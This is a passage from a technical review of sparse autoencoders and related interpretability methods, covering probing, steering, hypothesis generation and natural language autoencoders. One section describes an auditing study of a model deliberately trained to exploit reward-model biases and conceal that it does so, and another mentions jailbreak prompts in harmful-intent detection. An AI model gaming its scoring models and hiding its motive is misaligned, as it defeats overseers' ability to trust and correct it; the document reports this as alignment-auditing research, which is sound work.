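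Researchers can fine-tune a general SAE on text from the domain, train a small new SAE on that text, or train a small SAE to reconstruct only what the general one misses. In a test using textbooks and activations from Gemma 2B, the first two options preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the third. But fine-tuning hardly changed what the latents responded to. The SAE trained on the leftover error found rarer features, and two raters who didn't know which SAE each latent came from judged its latents more specific to the subject than those of the small new SAE.

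An SAE is also more likely to learn latents for events when it is trained on a small collection of text. A passage of 500 tokens is a negligible share of eight billion tokens but 0.05% of one million. If the passage has its own feature with a strength of 2, leaving that feature out of an SAE trained on the million tokens adds 0.002 to the error, half as much as leaving out genetics on ordinary text. This result is calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment.

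In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried domain text on a harder problem, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They suspected that the public Gemma Scope SAEs had missed features specific to chat, so they fine-tuned these SAEs on conversations. This closed about half the performance gap between SAE latents and an ordinary linear probe. Training new SAEs on conversations alone did about as well. Adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's training text made no significant difference.

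### Detecting a concept with chosen latents

Smith and colleagues wanted a detector that would also work on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. They trained probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the harmful ones came with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it had. The 3,850 test prompts came from different sources, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

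A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE latent did worse, although in some cases one from a fine-tuned SAE came close. Probes on five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected these probes to do better than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less room to learn accidental patterns.

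Part of the problem was information missing from the reconstruction. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations rebuilt by the original SAE, its AUROC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039.

A broader test gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained sparse probes on 16 or 128 latents and compared them with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

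They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the five classifiers would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, the SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't help on average when one answer was rare or training examples were scarce.

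An earlier report from Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology dataset. Those probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest activation, SAE probes beat the alternatives on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%, but this fell to 8.7% once the alternatives could also combine tokens. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called their results "substantially more negative" than those they first published.

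Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied to the DeepMind results that such tests don't measure the quality of an SAE, because a classifier restricted to a few concepts might not generalise better than an unrestricted one even if the SAE separated every concept perfectly. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAE lacked the right concept. Marks seems right to question the expectation that SAE probes should win, but his objection doesn't explain why the reconstruction loses information that a linear probe can use.

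### When the description is the problem

A latent can also fail on a task because its name is misleading. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from public descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that contained it, and 72 ordinary responses served as counterexamples. The test texts included difficult cases that used a related word with a different meaning.

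They tested detection by AUROC and steering by a score from 0 to 2. For steering, a language model rated whether the output contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output that fails completely on one of them gets 0. The results below are averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
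|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Using labels instead of descriptions to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the SAE's deficit therefore came from the descriptions, and the dictionary often contained a much better latent for the concept. However, a classifier that only counted words did about as well, so detecting many of these concepts required little understanding of the text.

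*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Shin and Kim (2026), also relies on descriptions, despite its title. They train an ordinary TopK SAE on sentence embeddings, with 12,288 latents and 32 active at a time, and then use GPT-4o-mini to name the latents. In one search about safety rules for machinery operators, turning off a latent named "industrial safety" moved the top result to ninth place and brought up sentences about regulations. The evidence for steering consists of examples like this one. Another latent responded to a football club, a warship and a Greek hero, all called Ajax, and the SAE's training included no signal to separate them.

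### Choosing latents that can steer

Labels improved detection in AxBench but not steering, so some researchers select latents by their effect on the model's output instead. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) introduces an output score, which measures whether a latent shifts the model's predictions towards the words its direction should promote. Dropping latents with low scores improved steering in both Gemma 2 models. This method needs no labelled examples because the expected words come from the latent's direction.

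In *Steering LLMs?*, a later reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) combined this score with labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a latent fired, and looked for latents whose share predicted a tag. They removed tags with fewer than 50 posts and removed latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches in each forum.

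In several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. The comparison favours the SAE because AxBench set the concepts beforehand, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had found a good latent. Simple tags also made the task easier, and prompting improved too. But the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both were used with their public descriptions, so easier names don't explain the whole gain. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

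These results weaken AxBench's negative conclusion about the latents themselves, but they don't show that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user names. Splitting, where an SAE divides one concept among several latents, may explain some of the remaining difficulty. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores aren't the best set for steering. Other latents whose directions are close to a labelled probe's often steer about as well, and the paper suggests adding them. This could recover a concept that has been split.

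### Reserving latents for known concepts

If the dictionary has no latent for a class, selection can't create one. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the concepts to the training loss. It reserves one latent for each concept on a list and leaves thousands of others to reconstruct everything else.

Their main experiment uses GPT-2, fine-tuned on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The six concepts are the kinds of fact a question can be about: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. For example, "Where did Thomas Heath Stafford go to college?" is labeled "university". The SAE takes the activation at the end of the question as input. It has six reserved latents and 10,000 free ones.

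Training starts with reconstruction, so that the SAE first learns a useful dictionary. It then continues with the loss

L = R + 0.001P + A + 0.01S + 0.5V

R is the reconstruction error and P an L1 penalty on the free latents. The other three terms tie the reserved latents to the concepts:

- A, for alignment, is low when the latent for the labelled concept is stronger than the other five reserved latents.
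- S, for separation, is the squared covariance between reserved and free latents. It discourages free latents from carrying the same information.
- V, for value, is low when a small network can predict the first token of the answer from the strength of the correct latent.

If c is the correct concept, the alignment term is

A = −log [ exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ]

where the sum covers the six reserved latents. When all six have the same strength, A is log 6, or about 1.79. If the correct latent has a strength of 3 and the others are silent, A falls to about 0.22. Unlike the contrastive loss in Temporal SAEs, this term rewards giving two questions the same active latent if they share a label.

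Reconstruction error can't easily outweigh A in this experiment, because every activation has a label and each concept accounts for a sixth of the questions. In ordinary text, a rare class such as genetics would contribute little to A unless the researchers gave labelled examples extra weight.

In layer 6, the correct reserved latent was the strongest on every held-out question with familiar wording. With new wording, such as "alma mater" instead of "college", it was the strongest 91% of the time. The latents therefore represent classes that recur across people and phrasings. In layer 0, which has processed little context, accuracy was 24% even on familiar wording.

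Yang and colleagues then tested whether they could control the model's answer by adding another concept's direction to the activation. For example, adding the university direction when the question asks for someone's birth date should make the model name that person's university. At the best strength, this worked about 85% of the time according to the detailed results, though the abstract gives 94.8%. About three-quarters of the failures still gave the right kind of answer, such as a university that was not the person's own. At five times that strength, the method worked only 23% of the time.

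Removing only the alignment loss reduced accuracy to chance, and swaps succeeded 5% of the time. When only the separation loss was removed, the reserved latents still identified 69% of newly worded questions, but again only 5% of swaps worked. A latent can thus predict a label fairly well while the information that affects the answer is elsewhere in the dictionary.

A second task used two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", with 20 possible relations. The reserved latents identified the correct relation at both steps every time, but at most 7.9% of swaps succeeded. With an ordinary SAE, less than 3% succeeded. A linear probe also steered less well than AlignSAE, even though it identified relations almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues think the success rate is low because the model's answer depends on information from many earlier tokens, while the swap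 changes only one position in one layer.

### Fixing every concept in advance

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, go further by leaving no free latents. They work with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from text, and reconstruct the numbers that represent its prompts. Their concepts are visual attributes such as blond hair, sitting, a coffee cup or a boat. They write the prompts, so they know which concepts each one contains.

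Every concept has a block of ten numbers. If a prompt contains the concept, the prompt's code includes that block, and otherwise those ten positions are zero. Training fits the blocks and a decoder that turns the code into the prompt's representation. Training doesn't have to determine which latents should be active, so the method needs no encoder or L1 penalty.

The ten numbers for a concept are the same in every prompt. With a linear decoder, the reconstruction is therefore a sum of fixed vectors:

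x̂ = Σ v_k, over the concepts k in the prompt

Here v_k is the decoder's output for concept k alone. The code has ten numbers per concept, but the method in effect learns one direction per concept, much like Makelov and colleagues' dictionary of known attributes. A concept's strength also never varies.

This structure makes new combinations possible. Suppose the training prompts describe a blond woman on a boat, a brown-haired woman on a boat and a brown-haired woman on a horse. If the concepts add up exactly, the first representation minus the second plus the third gives the representation of a blond woman on a horse, which none of the prompts described.

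El Harzli and colleagues trained the method on about 1,500 prompts in 12 minutes on one graphics processor. They then replaced brown hair with blond in combinations that were not in the training prompts, and looked at just over 50 of the images. The hair changed every time, but other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. The researchers caution that hair colour may be an easy case.

Labels alone don't prevent hedging here. Suppose "hat" isn't on the list, and hats are mentioned in half of the prompts with a gun and in no others. Reconstruction error is then lowest when the vector for "gun" includes half of the hat's direction. AlignSAE's free latents could represent the hat separately. In a dictionary without free latents, anything missing from the list ends up in the error or in the vectors for listed concepts.

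The decoder alone also can't identify which concepts a new representation contains. El Harzli and colleagues describe a version with an encoder, but it multiplies the encoder's output by a mask that marks which concepts are present. The mask comes from the labels, so the encoder can estimate the strength of a concept known to be present but can't detect whether a concept is present.

### Errors and shortcuts in the labels

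Supervised training, like labelled testing, relies on a list of concepts that covers only what someone has already thought of. This limit is clearest in the decoder-only method, but AlignSAE's free latents also have no names until someone inspects them. None of these studies measures how much such a list leaves out.

Labels can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as correct in CoLA, a standard collection of grammar examples. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the models' majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, native English speakers disagreed with 13%.

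On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent agreed with the majority more often than a logistic regression trained on CoLA's labels did. This suggests the regression had learned some of the annotators' mistakes. But the two had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. The regression also flagged many of the same labelling errors. In a separate test with up to half of the labels flipped at random, SAE probes were no better than logistic regression on average.

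Missing labels can cause similar problems. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that Stack Exchange users often leave out tags for secondary topics, so a latent may fire correctly on a post about Europe and still be counted as wrong. To reduce the influence of these apparent false alarms, they required a latent to fire on more of the post before it counted as a match.

Even correct labels can coincide with an accidental difference between the two groups. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82 by firing mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. In an early version of their data, Smith and colleagues found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Readable latents made both flaws easy to notice, though Kantamneni and colleagues could also find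 theirs by checking which tokens in ordinary text most activated a linear classifier.

A more basic worry is that supervision creates a latent that predicts the label without matching how the model represents the concept. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AlignSAE's one-to-one match comes from the training objective and may not reflect the model's own organisation. The two-step task gives some evidence of this problem, since perfect prediction came with very little control. AxBench gives similar evidence for linear probes, which were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Poor control shows that accuracy on the labels is not enough to establish a match, but it doesn't prove a mismatch, because the model may have copied the information to other tokens.

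### How many labels are enough?

The risk of chance matches sets a rough lower limit on how many labelled texts are needed to select a latent. Suppose an SAE has 65,536 latents that fire independently of the labels. On n labelled texts, the probability that a given latent matches every label is at most 1/2ⁿ. We should therefore expect up to one perfect match by chance with 16 texts, and up to about 0.001 with 26. Real latents are rarely perfect, so distinguishing a good one from a chance match takes more examples.

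Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 20 different amounts of labeled data, between 2 and 1,024 examples. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage at any size. This is evidence that training a dictionary without labels doesn't greatly reduce the number of labels needed later. It doesn't show how many labels a method such as AlignSAE needs during training.

The other studies indicate only roughly how many labels are needed. AxBench used 144 examples per concept, and Jørgensen and Hansen settled on at least 50 tagged posts because their matching score was unreliable with fewer. When Yang and colleagues extended AlignSAE to 91 relations from a database of facts, with up to 90 entities for each, the reserved latents identified 76% of test cases with new wording or people, compared with about 1% by chance. The two relations with noticeably lower accuracy had only four and six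 entities. That suggests a handful is too few, but the researchers didn't test the same relation with different numbers of entities.

Artificial labels are cheap. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each generated example, so 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. Making the examples varied enough is harder. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 after they translated the text into French. More English examples wouldn't have revealed the problem. Similarly, a thousand labelled tokens from the pea-plant question provide only one example of genetics.

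## When is learning without labels the better choice?

Labels help only with concepts that someone has already thought of. An SAE could still be useful for finding others, even if a classifier detects known concepts better. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs work best for discovering unknown concepts.

### Acting on concepts and discovering them

Peng and colleagues sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. The concept is an input when someone wants to detect it in text, steer a model towards it or make a model forget it. It is an output when someone asks which properties of a headline predict clicks, or what a language model represents while it adds two numbers. An "unknown" concept in this sense may be familiar, such as surprise, but the researcher can't tell beforehand that it is the answer.

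Most of the negative results on SAEs come from tasks where the concept was specified in advance. Examples include Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, the 500 concepts in AxBench, and Smith and colleagues' work on harmful intent, after which their team at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues think the poor results are unsurprising, because reconstructing an activation can only lose information, which puts a probe on latents at a disadvantage, and because prompting steers well since developers train models to follow instructions.

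Latents don't need to be as accurate for discovery as for detection. Suppose a latent fires on only 60% of surprising headlines. It would be a poor detector, but the headlines that activate it most strongly may still suggest the idea of surprise. The researcher can then check every headline for surprise directly, without the latent. Similarly, a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short" would still suggest the right class.

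A missing latent is a bigger problem in discovery than in detection, because a researcher can notice the gap from a low detection score but not from a list of discovered concepts. If SAEs tend to leave out rare features, discovery will work best for common concepts, which researchers are more likely to have thought of already.

The two kinds of task can also overlap. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses latents to find cues that distinguish AI-written text, then shows that these cues make strong classifiers. Peng and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs will become useful for known concepts too, and they acknowledge that some researchers consider acting on known concepts the more important problem.

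### Generating hypotheses about text

One of their two main examples is HypotheSAEs, a method that the same five researchers introduced earlier in 2025. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as how many clicks a headline received. The method has three steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on embeddings of the texts, without using the outcomes.
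2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave only a chosen number of them, such as 20.
3. Have GPT-4o compare texts on which a latent fires strongly with texts on which it fires weakly, and describe the difference.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised get more clicks".

A latent may predict the outcome even though its description doesn't, so Movva and colleagues work out how much can go wrong in the last step. For an outcome between 0 and 1, they define the separation S as the difference between the average outcome when something is present and when it is absent. They then prove that

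S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (1 − the higher of the two frequencies)

Precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent's firing, and the frequencies are how often the concept is present and how often the latent fires. For example, suppose the concept is present in 5% of headlines, the latent fires on 5%, and the latent's separation is 0.15. If precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is about 0.105, so the description must have a separation of at least 0.045. If both are 0.8, δ is about 0.21, which is larger than the latent's separation, so the result gives no guarantee. A predictive latent therefore ensures a predictive hypothesis only if the description is quite accurate.

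*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* tests HypotheSAEs on Upworthy headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews and US Congress speeches. HypotheSAEs and three other methods each produced 20 hypotheses per collection. GPT-4o-mini then marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis, and a regression tested whether the hypotheses predicted the outcome. The significance threshold was p < 0.0025, to allow for 20 tests. HypotheSAEs had 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and the other methods each had 20 to 24.

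NLParam is the most relevant comparison because it uses the outcomes to train the units that it later describes. It produced 24 significant hypotheses. Movva and colleagues think their method, HypotheSAEs, covers a wider range of ideas because it learns its latents separately from the prediction task. The difference was largest on headlines, where HypotheSAEs produced 15 significant hypotheses and NLParam produced 5, with both methods using the full training set. NLParam could use only part of the other two collections because it needs a language model to check every training text. Running it on all 200,000 Yelp reviews would have cost more than $500, compared with about $1 for HypotheSAEs.

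HypoGenic, which prompts a language model with labelled examples, predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than the SAE-based method, HypotheSAEs, although some of HypoGenic's best hypotheses nearly restated the rating, such as that the reviewer was disappointed. In a separate test, the methods had to recover topics that people had assigned to Wikipedia articles and congressional bills. On the articles, HypotheSAEs clearly beat a method that clusters embeddings, but on the bills it won only narrowly, with an F1 score of 0.67 against 0.65. Its hypotheses were sometimes too narrow, such as roads in New York State when the real topic was roads in the northeastern United States.

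Movva and colleagues also checked whether the hypotheses added anything to earlier research. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. After the researchers controlled for those phrases, 28 of the 33 significant hypotheses about the speeches still predicted the speaker's party. All 15 significant hypotheses about headlines remained significant after the researchers controlled for five hypotheses that another study had found with a language model, but each of the 15 was a weak predictor alone, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58.

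Because the SAE doesn't use the outcomes, researchers can also reuse its latents to study new questions. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes only the second step, selection, to account for background variables such as policy area. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies SAEs to chatbot output, and one of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 asks users for additional context much more often than GPT-5 does.

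### Confirming a discovery

HypotheSAEs trains its dictionary without labels, but its selection step uses the clicks, and its final test uses labels for each proposed concept. That test is necessary partly because some of a dictionary's many latents will predict the outcome by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore pairs large-scale hypothesis generation with large-scale testing.

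Label-free scores can't replace this test, because they don't measure whether a concept predicts clicks in new headlines. A person or a language model has to read new texts and mark whether the concept is present. This labelling is much easier after training than before, because the concept already has a name.

The test checks the latent's description rather than the latent itself, which may fire on only a few particular stories. The 45 successful hypotheses are therefore good evidence that the descriptions name recurring classes, but weaker evidence that the latents correspond to them.

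A researcher needs an experiment to show that a concept causes an outcome. Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story, so a difference in clicks is an effect of the headline as a whole. But a surprising headline may also be shorter or more emotional than the alternative. To isolate the effect of surprise, a researcher would have to write pairs of headlines that differ only in how surprising they are.

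The same applies to discoveries about a language model. Peng and colleagues' other main example is a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, who gave a model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". They found a latent for "rabbit" already active at the end of that line, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and they confirmed this by intervening on the model's activations. The discovery depended on a narrow latent, since a latent for all animals wouldn't have shown which rhyme the model had planned.

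### Rediscovering parts of images

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs could find concepts that people already know, because new discoveries can't be checked against known answers. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on activations from DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels. They then looked for latents that matched the labelled regions of ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which annotators have marked objects such as people and toilets. The SAEs were trained without these photographs or their labels.

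The other label-free methods were k-means, which assigns each image patch to one of 16,384 clusters, principal component analysis (PCA), and SemiNMF, which builds activations from non-negative amounts of learned directions:

| Method | Average precision | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.03 | 0.80 | 3% |
| PCA | 0.09 | 0.61 | 8% |
| SemiNMF | 0.09 | 0.70 | 8% |
| ReLU SAE | 0.22 | 0.75 | 26% |
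| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.39 | 0.79 | 58% |

Average precision measures how well a latent's strength ranks patches that show a class above those that don't. Purity is the share of a latent's 16 strongest patches that show the same class. Coverage is the share of classes for which at least one latent has an average precision of at least 0.3.

The SAEs did much better than the other methods on average precision and coverage, but k-means had slightly higher purity than either SAE in the table. A cluster can be pure and still contain only a small part of a class, such as one kind of chair leg. Its best examples would then look convincing, but it would miss most chairs. k-means had as many clusters as the SAEs had latents, so the SAEs' advantage over k-means can't come from having more candidates.

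These results depend heavily on the vision model. When Beattie and colleagues trained a Matryoshka TopK SAE on Perception Encoder, which was trained on images paired with text, coverage was only 9%. Even with DINOv3, the best SAE had no good latent for about 40% of classes.

Beattie and colleagues next trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and compared the latents with labels for ten body parts in other photographs. Seven of the ten parts had a latent with an average precision of at least 0.3. Parts that covered more patches generally had better latents than rare parts, as we would expect if reconstruction error favours common features. They suggest that a search for rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or a different learning method.

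Their last test is closest to a real scientific question. Some subspecies of two *Heliconius* butterfly species look almost identical because they have evolved to mimic each other. For three pairs of mimics, the researchers ranked latents by how well they separated one subspecies from the other:

selectivity = 2 × |q − 0.5|

Here q is the latent's AUROC for telling the first subspecies from the second. If q is 0.9, selectivity is 0.8. The ranking needs a subspecies label for each photograph but no labels for wing patterns.

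A butterfly expert on the team then looked at the five highest-ranked latents for each pair. In all three pairs, the top-ranked latent matched a trait that biologists already use to tell the mimics apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. Between 60% and 100% of the top five matched such a trait. One of the photographs that most strongly activated a latent turned out to have the wrong subspecies label. These results are encouraging, but the test had no comparison with k-means or PCA, and it counted only traits that were already known. Beattie and colleagues don't claim to have made a new biological discovery.

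### Describing activations in words

An SAE can describe an activation only by combining latents from a fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary language. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One, the verbalizer V, turns an activation x into a few short paragraphs of text. The other, the reconstructor R, turns this text back into an activation. Training minimises

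L = average of ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

This is the same reconstruction error as in an SAE, but text replaces the list of latents. The reconstructor trains on the error directly. The verbalizer outputs discrete words, so it trains by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that give better reconstructions.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments with only this training, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both copies on summaries that another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote about the text each activation came from. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from ordinary language. Explained variance is about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training. The method needs no human labels, but the summaries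 are a form of outside guidance that an SAE doesn't use.

An NLA could describe the activation for "allele" as representing a genetics term in an exam question about pea plants. This description gives both the class and the event without a separate direction for either. But training rewards any detail that helps reconstruct the activation, and the descriptions sometimes quote the original passage word for word. They can't copy all of a long text because they are limited to about 500 tokens.

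To test whether NLAs help with discovery, the researchers had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. This version's training data included documents about an invented research paper, which listed 52 biases in the models that score an AI's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the invented paper, the scoring models rated such recipes higher. The auditor succeeded if it found the common motive behind the odd behaviours.

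Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help, with or without access to the training data. The SAEs had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a scoring model.

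This counts against the broad claim that SAEs are good at discovering unknowns, since finding a hidden motive is a discovery task and Peng and colleagues list auditing among their proposed uses. The likely reason is that the SAE was trained on general text without the invented documents, so omitting a latent for the motive would have increased its reconstruction error only slightly. In an earlier study, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model. The NLA's training text also lacked the documents, but its two halves began as copies of the target model, which had already learned from those documents.

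Auditors with an NLA were better at finding the motive, but they didn't find significantly more of the individual biases. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer produced text about specific biases but not about the idea that connected them.

NLAs can also produce false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions against the original text, a substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than those about details, and claims that recurred on several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

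As with HypotheSAEs, someone therefore has to test what an NLA suggests. For instance, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its NLA descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it switched languages. The researchers searched the training data and found faulty examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

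NLAs use far more compute than SAEs because each description takes hundreds of tokens to write. Researchers also cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given claim, whereas an SAE at least lets them see which latents are active and remove one. So NLAs weaken the assumption that features must be disentangled before people can read an activation, but they don't weaken the case for separate latents when someone wants to trace or change one thing at a time.

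These open-ended questions are becoming more important in safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved away from its original goal of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. It now focuses more on monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and those investigations often require knowing what a model was representing when it acted.

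### Using the model's own neurons

Another option is to train nothing at all. The neurons in question sit in a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention modules. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, multiplied by the neuron's current strength:

layer output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, with neurons in place of latents. But the model learned these vectors by training to predict text, not to reconstruct activations. If single neurons are clear enough, we don't need an SAE, whose limited number of latents might leave out a rare but useful feature.

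Arora and colleagues had already found that neurons are as sparse as SAE latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire, examined the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Turning off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that was far more important than the others.

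The team also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a language model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison, as it is for SAE latents. Agents could also write passages that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, which is harder to do with a vague description.

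Goodfire's Nick Cammarata disputes the superposition explanation itself in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that famous examples of muddled neurons in an early image model came from flaws in the model's design. Changing the design, while keeping the same size and training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions of the network covered broader classes, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and didn't pack unrelated things together.

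Cammarata also estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. By contrast, when Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and methods differ greatly. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

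*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports similar results. It looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on prompts about a password-cracking tool and on prompts about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

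This example also shows that an interpretable neuron may not match a subject that a person would label, which is a weakness for anyone looking for classes. The "John" neuron has a clear function, but it doesn't separate computer security from religion. The 1% figure doesn't count such a neuron as mixed, because it adds only one concept at a time.

A small change in average loss can also hide serious damage to rare features, such as those for genetics. The 2.9% result shows that strong activations account for most of the effect on average loss, but weak activations may still contain useful information.

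In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions, strongest examples and effects on the output, without labelled examples of the target. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons thus seem to have much the same weakness as SAE latents when the concept is known in advance, but using them doesn't require training a dictionary.

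If these findings hold up, the original reason for training SAEs is weaker, at least for MLP layers, because the model's training would already have separated many features. Even then, not every vector would be readable. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, still see dictionaries as a promising alternative where neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns. For text embeddings, Peng and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs produced better hypotheses with an SAE than with individual embedding dimensions. Embedding dimensions aren't MLP neurons, so a direct comparison would run neurons and SAE latents from the same language model through HypotheSAEs and count how many hypotheses from each are confirmed on held-out text.
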